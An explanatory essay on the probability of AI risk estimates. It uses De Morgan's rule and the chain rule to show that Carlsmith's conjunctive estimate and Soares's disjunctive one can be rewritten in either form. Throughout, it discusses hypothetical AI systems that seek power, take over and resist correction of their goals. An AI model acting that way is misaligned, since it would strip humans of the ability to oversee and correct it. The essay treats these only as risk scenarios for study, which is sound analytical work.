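# Why any AI risk estimate can be written as either a conjunction or a disjunction

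## Two ways to lay out an AI risk estimate

Some people who study advanced artificial intelligence estimate the chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. There are no past cases to base an estimate on, so they usually break the future into parts, judge how likely each part is, and combine these judgements using the rules of probability.

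Some AI risk estimates list what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and others list what would have to happen for humanity to avoid one. Estimates laid out in these two ways can differ widely, with one well-known estimate near 5% and another above 90%.

### Events and how they combine

In probability theory, an event is anything that either happens or doesn't, usually within a stated period. Its complement is the event that it doesn't happen. The two probabilities add up to 1, so anyone who gives catastrophe a 5% probability also gives survival 95%, as long as "survival" means exactly the absence of that catastrophe over that period.

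A conjunction (AND) occurs only if all of its parts occur, and a disjunction (OR) occurs if at least one of them does. *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates both with a shopper named Mary. She will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry OR thirsty OR in need of a new coffee machine. She will also buy something if she has money AND she needs something AND the supermarket is open. The two descriptions are compatible because the OR list only spells out what "needs something" means.

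In an invented example, the supermarket is open on 90 of 100 evenings. Mary has money on 81 of those 90, and on 54 of those 81 she also needs something, so she shops. The probability that she shops on a given evening is 54%, and the probability that she does not is 46%.

The last fraction, 54 out of 81, is a conditional probability: the probability that Mary needs something *given* that the shop is open and she has money. The usual notation puts a vertical bar where English has "given". Multiplying along the chain recovers the total:

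P(shops) = P(open) × P(money | open) × P(need | open and money) = 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.667 ≈ 0.54

This rule holds for any conjunction, as long as each factor is conditional on all the earlier ones. Adding up the items in an OR list, however, counts any overlap more than once. Suppose that on those 54 evenings Mary is hungry on 40, thirsty on 25 and without a coffee machine on one. These add up to 66 rather than 54 because the sum counts twice the 12 evenings when she is both hungry and thirsty. A conjunction can never be more probable than its least probable part, and a disjunction can never be less probable than its most probable part.

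### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith laid out the risk as a conjunction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report covers only catastrophes that happen by 2070 and come from AI systems seeking power over people in ways nobody intended. The worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals may have reason to gain it and to resist attempts to take it back.

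The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. *Advanced* capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering or persuasion. It need not be better than people at everything. *Planning* means that the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans.

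Carlsmith gave six premises, each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
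| 4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is his "about 5%". The first premise is a forecast of AI progress, and readers can substitute their own. He gave the second a 20% chance of being false, to cover worlds where collections of specialised systems do the work and there is little need for an agent that plans. He gave the third 40% because he was uncertain how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get a system's objectives to lead only to behaviour its designers intended. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and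 he found it much harder to judge how difficult that is.

The fourth and fifth premises are partly about how people respond. Carlsmith expected "warning shots", which are smaller failures in weaker systems. The fourth premise requires that the world not respond to them adequately, and the fifth requires that it again fail to respond adequately after a trillion dollars of damage. He put that damage at roughly six times Hurricane Katrina's, which is still far short of humanity losing control of its future.

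He was not confident in these numbers. When he used low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't strictly fit all six premises.

These figures are out of date, and Carlsmith's later estimates are higher. In May 2022 he added a note to the report that put his overall estimate above 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no end date and isn't limited to the six-step scenario, so it isn't a direct update of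 the 5%.

The 2021 layout has stayed in use longer than its original estimates, partly because other people can fill in their own. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) to review the report and forecast its premises. Carlsmith (2023) describes the exercise in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who rejects the total can at least identify the step they disagree with.

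### Soares's list of what must go right

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, takes the opposite approach in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), posted under his forum name. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and "ruin" is his word for the catastrophe. Soares argues that most possible futures contain ruin and that survival is the outcome that takes careful steering. He was answering people who were baffled by his pessimism. They thought he was predicting that humanity would follow a narrow path to disaster, and they couldn't see how he could be confident of anything so specific.

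So he listed what has to go right, starting with the state of the world. There has to be some way to use early AGI, at a level of capability people can align, that keeps the world from being destroyed. At least one leading organisation has to know of such a plan, accept it, and have time to build, align and deploy the system. Soares thought this very likely requires either a single developer with a lead of several years or rivals who are all cautious and friendly enough not to rush one another. Governments also have to avoid clumsy actions that block the effort.

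Next, technical alignment researchers have to be central to how AGI gets built, and they have to spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Their work also has to be productive, and the problems have to be ones where different people's efforts add up, or else the researchers need a great deal of time. Much of this has to happen before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one until the research is finished.

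The third group concerns conduct inside the organisations that reach AGI first. Their teams need to care about alignment in the right way. Management has to tell real solutions from fake ones, possibly amid serious technical disagreement and very likely under immense social and time pressure. Team members have to notice danger signs, and may need a lot of standing with their colleagues for their warnings to have any effect. The team also must not split up or leak its technology, since either could give AGI to others and use up the lead that gave the team time to be careful.

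Soares put the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He did not get this figure by multiplying, and no item on the list has a number. He called the list a toy model of views that are subtler and harder to put into words. The estimate covers only misalignment. He left out deliberate misuse because he was fairly optimistic about the people involved, if the world overcame all the other obstacles. He also allowed that some items can substitute for others, so that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team, and that success at one makes success at the rest more likely.

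### Which outcome looks like the narrow target

The wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, classifies risk models by how catastrophe comes about, and cites Carlsmith's report and Soares's post as examples. Carlsmith's model is conjunctive because catastrophe requires every step to happen. Soares's is disjunctive because, apart from the substitutions he allowed, a single failure is enough for catastrophe, and survival requires every step to succeed.

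The layout changes which outcome a reader expects by default. Carlsmith's chain has six points at which the scenario can stop. For example, planning agents might turn out not to be very useful, or the first big accident might frighten governments into acting. A stop at any point prevents this particular catastrophe, so catastrophe seems to require an unlikely series of events. In Soares's list, failing to meet any one of a dozen or so demands leads to catastrophe. The reader thinks of an institution they have worked in and begins to doubt that anyone meets them all.

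The difficulty of alignment matters in both layouts, but it affects the outcome differently. Carlsmith's chain of conditions for catastrophe fails if alignment turns out to be manageable, even if every other condition holds. Solving alignment meets only one of Soares's three groups of requirements for a good outcome, though an exceptionally good solution might relax the other two.

Multiplying the probabilities adds to the effect. Suppose someone gives each of six steps a probability of 80%, conditional on the earlier ones. The product is about 26%. If these are steps to catastrophe, the risk is 26%, and if they are steps to survival, the risk is 74%. The two results are consistent, because the two sets of judgements describe different beliefs about the world. But a person who is unsure may well write down similar middling numbers for whichever list they are given. This habit underlies what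 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague, named the multiple-stage fallacy. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint that the framing of Carlsmith's report is closer to "avoid catastrophe" than to "reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely", and that this may bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates.

The layouts can't explain the whole gap between the two authors' estimates, because their lists also differ in content. Carlsmith gave 40% to his fifth premise, that power-seeking AI goes on to disempower nearly everyone, and nothing on Soares's list corresponds to it. A commenter called titotal objected under Soares's post that it assumed an early rogue AI was nearly certain to succeed, without even stating this as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, answered that human intelligence is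 a low bar. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook some 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after playing itself for about 72 hours. One game may not be good evidence about a contest for control of the world, but this dispute is about AI and people, and would be the same under any layout.

In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith tried the other layout on his own argument, turning the six premises into six ways for the catastrophe not to happen. He began with a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070 and arrived at about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is equivalent to his original 5% chance that it happens. He hoped the exercise would offset some framing effects, but he doubted that it did much, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

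Before either estimate was made, the 2011 post about Mary asked whether an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves its own intelligence, is a disjunctive or a conjunctive event. It argued that the many supposed routes to disaster depend on a long list of unstated assumptions that must all be true. One reply called the question a false dichotomy, since De Morgan's rule, a law of logic about negating AND and OR, lets anyone write the same event in either form. If that is right, does the layout of a risk estimate show anything about the size of the risk?

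## How negation turns a chain of failures into alternative ways to succeed

The reply under the 2011 post relies on a rule about negation: denying "A and B" gives "not-A or not-B", and denying "A or B" gives "not-A and not-B". The rule is named after Augustus De Morgan, a British mathematician who put it into modern formal logic in the 1840s. William of Ockham had written it out in words five centuries earlier.

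### Denying a chain

Suppose a catastrophe D occurs exactly when n failures all occur:

D = F₁ and F₂ and … and Fₙ

Write S for survival. If D does not occur, the failures did not all happen, so at least one of them is missing. And if at least one is missing, they did not all happen, so D did not occur. "D does not occur" and "at least one failure is missing" are therefore true in exactly the same futures:

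S = not-D = not-F₁ or not-F₂ or … or not-Fₙ

If the catastrophe requires every failure in a chain, then preventing any one of them is a way to survive. The same argument works in reverse for Soares's list. If survival requires G₁ and G₂ and so on, then ruin follows from not-G₁ or not-G₂ or so on. That is how he could list many joint requirements for survival and call the resulting risk disjunctive.

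D must happen exactly when all the failures do, because if the catastrophe could also happen without F₃, not-F₃ would not be enough for survival. For Carlsmith's six premises, D therefore has to mean only the catastrophe in which all six hold by 2070, and S has to mean that this catastrophe does not happen.

Six premises allow 64 combinations of true and false. D is one of them and S is the other 63. This count doesn't determine the probability of D, because the combinations need not be equally likely. One in 64 is 1.6%, while Carlsmith's figures give 5.1%, and other people's figures could give almost anything. Some combinations are impossible, because power-seeking can't grow to disempower humanity if it never began.

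### The chain rule

The multiplication that gave Mary's 54% and Carlsmith's 5% is the chain rule of probability:

P(F₁ and … and Fₙ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂) × … × P(Fₙ | F₁ and … and Fₙ₋₁)

It follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A). For three stages, putting the definition into the right-hand side gives

P(F₁) × [P(F₁ and F₂) / P(F₁)] × [P(F₁ and F₂ and F₃) / P(F₁ and F₂)]

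and everything cancels except P(F₁ and F₂ and F₃). The rule makes no assumption about how the events influence one another. Its only condition is that the events after the vertical bars have some chance of happening, since otherwise there is nothing to divide by. If a stage has no chance at all, the whole chain has probability zero and the later factors don't matter.

The chain rule is exact even when the stages are not independent. Two events are independent when learning that one occurred leaves the probability of the other unchanged. *Intersections and Unions of Events* (2019), a lecture from Berkeley's CS 70 course, includes an exercise on the chance that four cards drawn from a shuffled deck without replacement are all clubs. The first card is a club with probability 13/52. Each club drawn leaves fewer behind, so the probabilities for the next three, given that all the earlier cards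 were clubs, are 12/51, 11/50 and 10/49. The product is about 0.26%. Ignoring the dependence and using 1/4 for every draw would give 0.39%, which is nearly 50% higher.

The order of the events doesn't matter either. Blitzstein and Hwang, in a probability textbook, call the rule "n! theorems in one" because n events can be ordered in n! ways, which is 720 for six premises. Their example is the chance that the first of two cards is a heart and the second is red. Starting with the first card, it is 1/4 × 25/51 = 25/204. Starting with the second card, it is 1/2 × 25/102, which is also 25/204. Here 25/102 is the chance that the first card is a heart given that the card drawn after it is red. A conditional probability is how likely one event is given that another happens, and the other event doesn't have to come earlier or cause anything.

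Two of Carlsmith's premises can be swapped in the same way. He gave 80% to strong incentives to build APS systems, and then 40% to the alignment premise, which says that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. In a shorter version of the argument in an appendix, he dropped the incentives premise and lowered the alignment premise to 35%, because without strong incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy.

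Take 100 futures in which APS systems are feasible. Strong incentives exist in 80 of them, and the alignment premise holds in 32 of those 80. It holds in 35 of the 100 overall. So if we ask about alignment first, the probability is 35%, and the probability of strong incentives given that alignment is hard is 32/35, or about 91%. Carlsmith never stated that 91%, but the numbers he did state imply it. The two orders give the same result for the first three premises:

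0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.208

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.914 = 0.208

### Dividing survival by the first premise that fails

De Morgan's rule says that survival is an OR of six events, but it doesn't say how to combine their probabilities. The trick is to cut survival into pieces that cannot overlap, by asking which premise is the first to fail:

S = not-F₁, or (F₁ and not-F₂), or (F₁ and F₂ and not-F₃), and so on

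Every future in S has exactly one first failure, so it falls into exactly one piece. Since no two pieces can occur together, the axioms of probability let us add their probabilities to get the probability of S. Each piece is a short chain, so the chain rule gives its probability.

| First premise to fail | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are not feasible by 2070 | 0.35 | 0.350 |
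| 2. They are feasible, but there are no strong incentives to build them | 0.65 × 0.20 | 0.130 |
| 3. Aligned systems are not much harder to build | 0.52 × 0.60 | 0.312 |
| 4. Deployed systems do not seek power with high impact | 0.208 × 0.35 | 0.073 |
| 5. Their power-seeking does not disempower humanity | 0.1352 × 0.60 | 0.081 |
| 6. The disempowerment is not an existential catastrophe | 0.0541 × 0.05 | 0.003 |
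| Total | | 0.949 |

The probabilities of the six premises multiply to 0.051. Each piece is the amount by which the running product falls at that step (from 1 to 0.65, from 0.65 to 0.52, and so on), so the pieces must add up to the total fall from 1 to 0.051, which is 0.949.

Carlsmith's own inverted version has the same structure, although he didn't print the separate pieces. He made each of his six ways to avoid catastrophe conditional on the earlier ones not having happened. For the third way, he wrote the condition as "not (1 or 2)", which is equivalent to "not-1 and not-2" by De Morgan's rule. Since 1 and 2 are now ways to avoid catastrophe, this means that his first two original premises both hold. Each new percentage is therefore 100% minus the old one under the same condition. Once he had made the two versions consistent, as he said he tried to, the chance of avoiding catastrophe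 had to be 95%. The exercise could have revealed a conflict in his judgements if he had answered the inverted questions differently, and he did find the cross-check somewhat helpful.

The shares in the table depend on the order of the questions, so they don't reliably rank what protects us. In the table's order, manageable alignment accounts for 31 points and weak incentives for 13. If the alignment question comes before the incentives question, the share for manageable alignment rises to 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42 points, and the share for weak incentives drops to about 2. The total for the first three premises is 79 points either way. The shares shift because in about 11 of every 100 futures, APS systems are feasible, incentives are weak, and alignment is manageable, and each of these futures is counted only under whichever of the two premises comes first.

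### Why the six ways do not simply add up

Adding Carlsmith's six chances of failure gives 215%, which is wrong partly because these are conditional probabilities. The 60% chance that the third premise fails applies only to the 52% of futures in which the first two hold, so it contributes 31 percentage points rather than 60.

Using unconditional probabilities would not fix the sum, because the six ways to survive overlap. If APS systems never become feasible, no deployed APS system seeks power and no such power-seeking grows to disempower anyone, so the fourth and fifth premises fail along with the first. A plain sum would count the 35% of futures in which APS systems never become feasible at least three times.

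Another example from CS 70 shows how to correct for overlap. Someone rolls a red, a blue and a green die and wants to know the chance of at least one of three results: the red die shows 3 or 4, the blue die shows 5, or the green die shows 1 or 6. These results occur in 72, 36 and 72 of the 216 possible rolls. The three counts add up to 180, or 83% of all rolls, but as with Mary's 66 evenings, the sum includes some cases more than once.

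There are 12 rolls with the red and blue results, 24 with the red and green, and 12 with the blue and green. Subtracting these 48 leaves 132. This total leaves out the 4 rolls with all three results, since the first step counted them three times and the second subtracted them three times. Adding them back gives 136, or 63%. Mathematicians call this method inclusion–exclusion.

De Morgan's rule gives the count faster. "At least one result occurs" is the negation of "none of the results occurs", and none occurs in 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 of the 216 rolls, so at least one occurs in 216 − 80 = 136. For six overlapping events, inclusion–exclusion and sorting the outcomes by which event occurs first are both exact, but inclusion–exclusion can take 63 terms, one for every possible combination of events, while sorting takes six.

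### Making catastrophe itself an OR

De Morgan's rule turns an AND for catastrophe into an OR for survival, so it changes the event as well as the form. Someone could accept this and still insist that catastrophe, unlike survival, is by nature a conjunction and therefore unlikely.

But one event can take both forms without any switch from catastrophe to survival. Let X be anything at all, say that a coin tossed tomorrow lands heads (and ignore the chance that it lands on its edge). Then

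D = (D and X) or (D and not-X)

D = (D or X) and (D or not-X)

The first line divides catastrophe into two routes, one with heads and one with tails. The second line expresses it as two requirements, one in each bracket, and both are met exactly when D occurs. If D occurs, both brackets are true however the coin lands. If D does not occur, the first is true only on heads and the second only on tails, so one of them is false.

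With Carlsmith's 5.1% and a fair coin that has no connection with AI, the routes "catastrophe and heads" and "catastrophe and tails" each have a probability of 2.55%, and they add up to 5.1%. The requirements "catastrophe or heads" and "catastrophe or tails" each have a probability of 5.1% plus half of 94.9%, which is about 52.6%. Multiplying these gives about 28%, more than five times too much, because without a catastrophe the coin can satisfy only one of the requirements. Under the chain rule, we multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second *given* the first, which is 5.1/52.6, or 9.7%, and the result is 5.1%.

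Ten coins would divide the same catastrophe into 1,024 routes without putting anybody in greater danger.

The reply under *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* claimed that any Boolean function, meaning a rule that takes true-or-false inputs and returns a true-or-false output, can be written either way. "Catastrophe occurs" is such a function if a list of events determines whether it occurs. One standard layout in logic, *disjunctive normal form*, is an OR of ANDs. Each combination of inputs that leads to catastrophe becomes an AND, and these ANDs are joined with OR. The other, *conjunctive normal form*, is an AND of ORs. Each combination that does not lead to catastrophe becomes an OR that is true when at least one input differs from that combination, and these ORs are joined with AND.

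Carlsmith's argument, "F₁ and F₂ and … and F₆", already has both forms. It is an OR of ANDs with only one AND, and it is also an AND of six ORs with one item each. The fourth premise also contains an OR. Leaving aside its condition about a trillion dollars of combined damage, the premise is that *some* deployed systems seek power, which means this system does, or that one, or another. Its negation is that every deployed system avoids seeking power. So the fourth way to survive, a single item in the OR, is a long AND when written out in full.

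### A formula with both forms in it

Actual models of AI risk also mix conjunctions and disjunctions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lays out the future as a tree with four junctions. The first is whether transformative AI (TAI), defined as AI that can perform every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within some chosen period, which has probability p₁. If TAI arrives, the probability that it takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere, is p₂. If it takes over, the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start is p₃.

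If the goals are good at the start, things can still go wrong later. Growiec and Prettner give the example of an AI whose rapid economic growth causes severe climate change. The best path for humanity would then be a different one, but the AI resists any change to its goals. They call an AI "corrigible" if it can correct its objective in such a situation, and p₄ is the probability that it cannot. Earlier economic work had treated the arrival of TAI as a one-off risk, and this last junction allows for a delayed disaster. The probability of doom, which here covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, is

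p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

This is an OR of two ANDs. The factor (1 − p₃) keeps the two routes apart, in the same way as dividing survival by the first failure does, so it is safe to add them. Both terms contain p₁p₂. Taking that out leaves p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄, which equals p₃ + p₄ − p₃p₄, and this in turn equals 1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄). So

p(doom) = p₁p₂[1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]

In words, doom requires arrival AND takeover AND (misalignment OR a failure to correct). The term in square brackets applies De Morgan's rule to probabilities, so the chance that at least one of two things goes wrong is 1 minus the chance that both go right. The events don't need to be independent as long as p₄ is conditional on a takeover by an AI whose goals were good at first, as it is in the tree.

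Negating the whole expression gives the conditions for survival: no arrival, OR no takeover, OR (good goals AND the ability to correct them). Negation turns the OR inside an AND into an AND inside an OR. Neither of the EA Forum's two labels clearly suits this model, because two steps must both happen for there to be any danger, and after them there are two separate ways to fail.

Growiec and Prettner put several sets of values, which they describe as illustrations only, into the formula. Three of these sets, shown under their original names, give similar totals. The last three columns divide the probability of survival by the junction in the tree where doom is avoided.

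| Scenario | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Doom | No TAI | TAI but no takeover | Takeover that goes well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 18.75% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15.2% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% |

People who held the second and third sets of beliefs would report nearly the same risk, even though one group expects humans to keep control and the other expects humans to lose it but be well looked after. Growiec and Prettner point out that scenarios with the same p(doom) lead to different economic growth and welfare. In their account, growth becomes explosive only after a takeover, when slow human decisions no longer hold it back.

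### What follows for the size of the risk

We can't tell how large a risk is from whether its estimate is written as a conjunction or a disjunction. A chain of six stages, each 99% likely given the earlier ones, has a probability of about 94%. Six alternative routes, each with a probability of 0.1%, have a combined probability of at most 0.6%. To argue that a risk is unlikely because it's conjunctive, or likely because it's disjunctive, we need probabilities for the parts, and those have to come from beliefs about AI and institutions.

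Some valid ways of dividing up an event are more informative than others. The coin split is valid, but learning how the coin landed wouldn't change your estimate of the risk, and you would already need the probability of catastrophe to work out the probability of "catastrophe and heads". Blitzstein and Hwang warn that a badly chosen division makes a problem worse by replacing one difficult probability with n of them. Carlsmith chose his premises because they divided his main uncertainties into "chunks" that felt roughly right to him, and he wrote that he would feel a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of them were false.

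## Requirements for catastrophe, requirements for survival and what each list bounds

Soares's dozen or so requirements for survival are not the negation of Carlsmith's six premises. Negating the premises gives a disjunction, in which one false premise is enough for survival, whereas Soares's list is a conjunction, in which survival needs every requirement to be met. Accepting his list therefore adds a belief about the world, for instance that a careful and well-run AI project won't save anybody if its researchers run out of time.

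### Soares's example with three requirements

Soares drew this distinction in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which he published with Carlsmith's replies interspersed. Carlsmith had already turned his six premises into six ways to avoid catastrophe. This did not reassure Soares, because it only restated a 5% AND for catastrophe as a 95% OR for survival. Soares wanted Carlsmith to start afresh, write out survival as an AND, and then try to reconcile the result with the 5%.

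As an illustration, Soares proposed that humanity needs three things to be alive in 2070:

- at least 20 years to prepare,
- an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy, and
- a research culture that is competently alert to alignment.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these three requirements for survival probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Their product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He was showing how an estimate feels when survival is written as the conjunction, and he feared that Carlsmith's low figure came mostly from writing catastrophe as the conjunction instead.

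Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that its result depends mainly on the claim that humanity needs all three things to survive, and that this claim clearly shouldn't get a probability of 100%. Humanity might survive even if powerful AI arrives within 20 years, and a research community that isn't especially competent might still solve a fairly easy version of the problem.

His objection makes a large difference to the total. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving when at least one of the three things is missing. Then

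P(survival) = 0.225 × 1 + 0.775 × 0.20 = 0.225 + 0.155 = 0.38

The chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 38%, although Soares's three probabilities haven't changed. If the chance of surviving without all three is 40%, the total is 53.5%, making survival more likely than not. The "× 1" in the first term is also an assumption, because it treats the three things as guaranteeing survival. If they give only a 90% chance of survival, the 38% drops to about 36%.

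Carlsmith was unsure what "the probability that you need all three" could mean. He already gave some probability to surviving without them, so it would have to be a probability about what his own probability should be, and he doesn't like assigning those. The calculation above avoids the problem because it needs only the probability of survival when something on the list is missing.

Eli Lifland's review criticized Carlsmith's report for being framed around avoiding catastrophe. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which players often aim for a position from which they would be confident of winning. For AI, that would be a state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. His examples of an intermediate "win condition" included an agreement among the major developers to slow down and the use of safer AI to police dangerous AI. Readers of the six premises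 tend to picture one system, or a few, and ask how likely it is to take over, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be and that all of them have to avoid deploying such a system.

Carlsmith answered that asking for a near-ideal outcome would bring in human misuse of AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems is necessary, and that his report could have emphasised this more. That requirement is very close to survival, so it adds little until someone works out what meeting it would take.

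### Two exact lists for one future

Could Carlsmith's list and Soares's both be right? A list is exact if each of its conditions is necessary for the event and together they are sufficient. Suppose catastrophe D happens exactly when F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ all happen, and survival S, the absence of D over the same period, happens exactly when G₁, G₂, …, Gₘ all happen.

If one survival requirement, Gⱼ, is missing, S does not occur, so D must. D needs all of its conditions, so F₁ to Fₙ all occur. The absence of any single survival requirement therefore entails every condition for catastrophe.

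An event is at least as probable as anything that entails it, so P(Fᵢ) ≥ P(not-Gⱼ) = 1 − P(Gⱼ). In other words,

P(Fᵢ) + P(Gⱼ) ≥ 1

for every pair made of one condition for catastrophe and one requirement for survival. The probabilities here are unconditional.

Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.4 to a necessary condition for catastrophe and 0.5 to a necessary condition for survival. These add up to 0.9, so in at least 10% of futures neither condition is met, and neither catastrophe nor survival can happen. But every future contains one or the other, so the person has to change a number or admit that one of the conditions isn't necessary. Adding forgotten items to the lists won't help, because the contradiction doesn't depend on the lists being sufficient.

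Even without numbers, the entailment shows that some pairs of lists can't both be exact. If Carlsmith's premises and Soares's three requirements were both exact, an incompetent research culture would guarantee that APS systems become feasible by 2070, that there are strong incentives to build them, and that the world fails to contain them. But if such systems are too hard to build by 2070, the researchers' attitudes to alignment can't cause Carlsmith's catastrophe, so at least one of the two lists isn't exact.

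Exact pairs do exist, but their survival requirements are much easier to meet. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the three conditions for doom correspond to two requirements for survival: that no AI takes over with bad goals, and that no AI takes over with good goals it later can't correct. With 50% at every junction, these requirements have probabilities of 87.5% and 93.75%. Both hold automatically if transformative AI never arrives, whereas Soares's requirement about research culture does not.

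Of Carlsmith's six percentages, only the 65% for the feasibility of APS systems is unconditional and can go straight into the inequality. His 40% for the alignment premise can't be used directly with the 50% that Soares's example gives to having 20 years to prepare, even though these are the same two numbers that just produced a contradiction. The 40% is conditional on APS systems being feasible and on strong incentives to build them, and 48% of futures don't meet that condition. Over all futures, the premise could have a probability anywhere from about 21% to about 69%, depending on the probability he would give it in that 48%.

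Using the total risk in place of Fᵢ avoids this trap. Survival can't be more probable than something it strictly requires, so P(D) + P(Gⱼ) ≥ 1. If the total risk is 5%, every strict requirement for survival must have a probability of at least 95%. Anyone who gives a strict requirement 50% has accepted a risk of at least 50%, whatever they think about the other requirements. So Carlsmith could have agreed that humanity has only an even chance of getting 20 years to prepare, but he couldn't also have agreed that survival requires them. His reply to Soares suggests that they disagree at least partly about what survival requires, not only about how likely each requirement is to be met.

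### Floors and ceilings

Lists of conditions are rarely exact, but an inexact one can still set a limit on the risk. If a set of conditions guarantees catastrophe, the risk is at least their joint probability. If catastrophe requires all of them, the risk is at most that probability. Lists of conditions for survival limit the probability of survival in the same way, and subtracting that limit from 100% gives a limit on the risk.

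| The conditions together are | Limit on the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient for catastrophe, not necessary | At least their probability | Carlsmith's six premises, 5.1%: risk at least 5.1% |
| Necessary for catastrophe, not sufficient | At most their probability | APS systems feasible by 2070, 65%: risk at most 65% |
| Sufficient for survival, not necessary | At most 100% minus their probability | A lasting worldwide ban on powerful AI, say 30%: risk at most 70% |
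| Necessary for survival, not sufficient | At least 100% minus their probability | Soares's three requirements, 22.5%: risk at least 77.5% |

The 65% is an upper bound only on the probability of the catastrophe Carlsmith had in mind, one caused by APS systems by 2070. Other kinds of AI disaster could happen without APS systems.

Carlsmith's 5.1% and the 77.5% in Soares's example are both lower bounds, so they don't contradict each other. A risk of 80% would satisfy both. Carlsmith disagrees with Soares only if he also believes that the true risk isn't far above his lower bound, and whether it is depends on how many catastrophes his premises leave out.

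### What falls outside Carlsmith's premises

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential risk from AI into two terms. If C is some specified catastrophe and E is a permanent existential outcome, then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not-C)

A chain of steps towards one catastrophe can estimate only the term containing C. The remainder includes outcomes such as people gradually and permanently losing power without any single disaster.

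Soares assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument, which multiply to 77%. For the full six premises he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He believed the real risk was higher than either figure, partly because some catastrophes don't strictly satisfy the premises. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Soares was mostly thinking that someone might unintentionally deploy a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy. He also expected the future to violate some clause of Carlsmith's conditions in a strange way nobody had predicted.

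Carlsmith put less weight on the scenarios his premises leave out. He argued that nearly every story of AI seizing power includes a trillion dollars of damage, the disempowerment of humanity and the loss of its future, so those premises exclude very little. He also thought the main stories all involve strong incentives to build the system and a hard alignment problem. He thought the premises were most likely to miss scenarios where the incentives are weaker, perhaps because someone builds the system out of scientific curiosity, or where alignment is easy and people botch it anyway. He didn't think these came close to making up more than half of the total risk from power-seeking AI.

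If less than half of the risk lies outside the premises, the total is less than double the part inside them. With Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, the total would be below about 10%. He guessed that routes outside the premises added only a percentage point or two. So those routes can't explain why Carlsmith arrived at 5% and Soares at 77%. Most of that difference comes from the probabilities they gave to the same premises.

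Lifland's figures give another measure of the remainder. His probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, for a product of 30%. He put the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI, whether or not it fits the six premises, at roughly 35–40%. The remainder is 5 to 10 percentage points, or between a seventh and a quarter of his total. Some of it may come from asking a broader question, because AI can cause a catastrophe without seeking power, for example when people misuse it.

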